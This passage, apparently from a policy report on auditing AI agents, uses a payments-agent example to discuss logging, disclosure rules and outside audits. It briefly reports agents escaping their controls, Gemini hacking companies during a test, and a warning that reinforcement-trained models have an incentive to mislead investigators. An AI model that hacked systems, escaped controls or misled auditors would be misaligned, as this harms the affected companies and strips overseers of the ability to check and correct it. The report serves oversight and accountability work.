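| Which phases does the log cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation between agents | The same, plus session starts, stops and restarts |
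| Which rules can a program check? | Configurable structural rules | R1, R2 and R3 |
| How far can an auditor trace responsibility? | To the component that made the call, and only partly beyond it | To the session, the approval and the person who gave it |
| What protects the log from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain | Signatures, a hash chain and a nightly hash sent to the accountant |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The bank statement can replace lost transfers, but nothing replaces lost approvals |

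The fourth question matters most when several agents share the work. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that delegates a task to a second, which uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log holds only the second agent's call, an auditor can see which agent made the request but not which one started the task.

The researchers' tracing method partly addresses the sixth question. It hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tested. The signal cannot show whether anyone approved a payment, so it would be of little use for R1.

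A buyer comparing two products could use the card to rule one out before any agent runs. But the card would look the same after a month with no violations as after a month with many, so it can't replace the September report. Nian and colleagues set no minimum coverage, leaving that choice to each deployment, and say they have no empirical guidance on how much is enough. They also have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system using all five criteria.

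Under one proposal, papers that claim an agent is safe would include a card, and frameworks for building agents would generate part of it automatically from their settings. This seems sensible, because a person filling in the card by hand may describe the logging they intended to have rather than the logging they actually have.

### What companies disclose

Published accounts of known violations usually contain much less information than the September report. Manifold Security's ledger lists 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, with a median of 70 days to disclosure. According to IT Brew, only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12%, or about seven incidents, gave the exact model and version. Without the version, a customer can't tell whether their agent runs on the model that misbehaved.

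Manifold sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that disclosure is poor. It also decided which details are essential and what counts as full disclosure. Another assessor might get 20% instead of 12%, but probably not a figure high enough to count as good practice.

In September 2026, OpenAI committed to reporting misalignment and published six cases with its reporting framework. The cases show readers what can go wrong, but as OpenAI warned, readers cannot use them to estimate how often it does, because the cases do not include a count of runs without incident.

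Clean results alone would be just as misleading. Suppose 100 companies use the same payments agent for 400 transfers a month each, and 0.1% of transfers are violations. About 67 of the companies will have a clean month. If only they publish, readers will see 26,800 transfers without a violation and calculate an upper bound of 0.011%, a ninth of the true rate. If only the other 33 publish, and list just their incidents, readers will see about 40 violations but won't know how many transfers to divide by. Readers can estimate the rate correctly only if all 100 companies report their violations and number of transfers on dates fixed in advance.

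Results would also need a common format, which does not exist yet. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and lists three organisations that called standards for logging and observing agents underdeveloped. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop asked for common formats for documenting incidents and for detailed records of deployed models, agents and third-party dependencies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as areas for further work.

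### EU rules on logs and incidents

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act contains these duties:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
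- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The Act calls this post-market monitoring.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the gravest cases.

The first three duties apply even if nothing goes wrong.

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of this through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The earlier date was 2 August 2026 (National Law Review). For products such as medical devices and lifts, and for their safety components, the new date is 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter,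 but in practice they presumably start on the same dates because they depend on the postponed definition of a high-risk system.

Paying suppliers is not among the high-risk areas that Legal 500 lists, so the payments agent would probably remain outside these rules even in 2028. An agent that screens job applicants would be in a listed area, but if its provider puts it on the market before December 2027, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Operators will want to know whether a new model counts as such a change.

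Six months of logs would not be enough to check R3, or to investigate a violation that becomes known much later. OpenAI disclosed the October 2025 file upload eleven months after it happened, and a log kept for only the six-month minimum could have been deleted five months before the disclosure.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, even though it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission was also questioning Anthropic by late November.

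### US rules and voluntary practices

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has escaped its controls, so the states' rules matter most. Fischer and Presta summarise three of them. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. All three use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and none of the agent escapes made public by the end of November had clearly met it.

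According to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, the RAISE Act also requires safety protocols, testing and regular audits. They object that the act selects models by the money and computing power spent on training, which is a poor guide to what an agent can do with its tools. A cheap model with access to a bank account could do more damage than an expensive one without it. They would instead judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting.

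The federal government relies on voluntary measures. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. In September six companies signed a White House accord with four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls track how models behave during training and deployment.
2. Internal teams verify that the monitoring works.
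3. Outside auditors assess the controls and the monitoring independently.
4. A committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The second and third layers could produce the kind of detection figure in the September report. The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and neither Reuters nor Baker Botts lists publishing the audits among the commitments.

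Several of the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October would suit the payments company. According to National Law Review's summary, the operator keeps tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that include rejected tool calls, and ensures that agents cannot interfere with them. Before restarting an agent after an incident, it confirms that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. It also replays the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and records the decision to restart and the risk it has accepted. The agencies ask organisations to share control incidents and near-misses with the government. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also want details made public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

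| Rule or commitment | Who it covers | When it applies | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: keeping logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Always | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act: post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | Always | In practice, presumably the same dates |
| AI Act: incident reports for high-risk systems | Mainly their providers | Serious incidents only | In practice, presumably the same dates |
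| AI Act: incident reports for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents only | August 2025 |
| California: incident reports | Frontier developers | Critical incidents only | In force |
| New York and Illinois: incident reports | Frontier developers | Critical incidents only | Beginning of 2027 |
| New York: protocols, tests and audits | Frontier developers | Always | Beginning of 2027 |
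| US agencies' practices: logs and tests of monitors | Voluntary | Always | October 2026 |
| US agencies' practices: reports to the government | Voluntary | Incidents and near-misses | October 2026 |
| White House accord: controls and audits | Six signatories | Always | First deadlines December 2026 and January 2027 |

The duties that always apply concern keeping records and testing controls, and none specifically requires a company to publish how many actions it checked and how many violations it found. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at its May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting (a formal notice to a government body) from information sharing (the continuing exchange of knowledge between companies, researchers and governments). The September report would be information sharing, which is voluntary for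 the payments company.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write down, before releasing a model, the claims they rely on to show that it is safe for national security. An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For the payments agent, the September report would serve as the set of claims. If the accountant later found a payment missing from the log, that would be an incident even if the bookkeeper had approved the payment, because it would weaken the claim of complete coverage. This definition would encourage companies to make modest claims, since a company that reports its coverage as unknown has less to correct. A regulator would therefore have to require certain claims to keep reports from becoming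 empty.

### Who should see the log

The main argument for outside checks is that the people who run an agent usually benefit from a clean result. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting incidents, and they call for strong conflict-of-interest rules and ways to make reporting less burdensome. A 2026 case involving Google fits their concern. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observes that virtually all the new cases of agents behaving badly were discovered after the fact. He adds that the pact's signatories agreed to bring outside experts into their development process, with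 the power to blow the whistle.

Publishing the log itself would let anyone recount the violations using their own definition, which even an honest summary doesn't allow.

For the payments company, the objections to full publication seem decisive. The log contains suppliers' names, prices and account details. It also shows which requests the gate refused and which it let through, which would help someone plan a fraud. A company that has just found a weakness also needs time to repair it. In IT Brew, Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, suggests contacting the software's users before telling the public. But a company can also use unfinished repairs as an excuse, and in the same article Hal Lonas of Trulioo, an identity-verification company, says he considers 70 days far too long.

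National Law Review predicts that the agencies' definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. It advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the findings. This is reasonable for a company that expects to be sued, but it makes outsiders less likely to read the findings. That is a good reason to produce the routine monthly report separately from any investigation.

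A compromise is to publish the report and let one outsider see the log. The accountant could do the following:

- get the bank statement directly from the bank
- compare the log with the nightly hashes
- run the rules with a separate program
- plant violations in the test copy without telling the engineer which ones
- choose which sessions to read in full

This would catch a mistake in the company's monitor, and probably most attempts to remove transfers from the log. It would not reveal an unlogged action that left no trace elsewhere. The accountant also shouldn't rely on the agent's explanations. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise this. R1 to R3 avoid the problem because the accountant can check them without asking the agent.

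Sometimes no single auditor can obtain all the evidence. The bank has the payment records, the email provider has the messages, and the model's developer knows whether the model changed under the same name. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties with different parts of the record could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding all of it. A small company can often ask its bank for a statement, but it has little power to make a model developer disclose an unannounced update. If the developer has not confirmed that the model stayed the same, the company's report should say so next to the version name.
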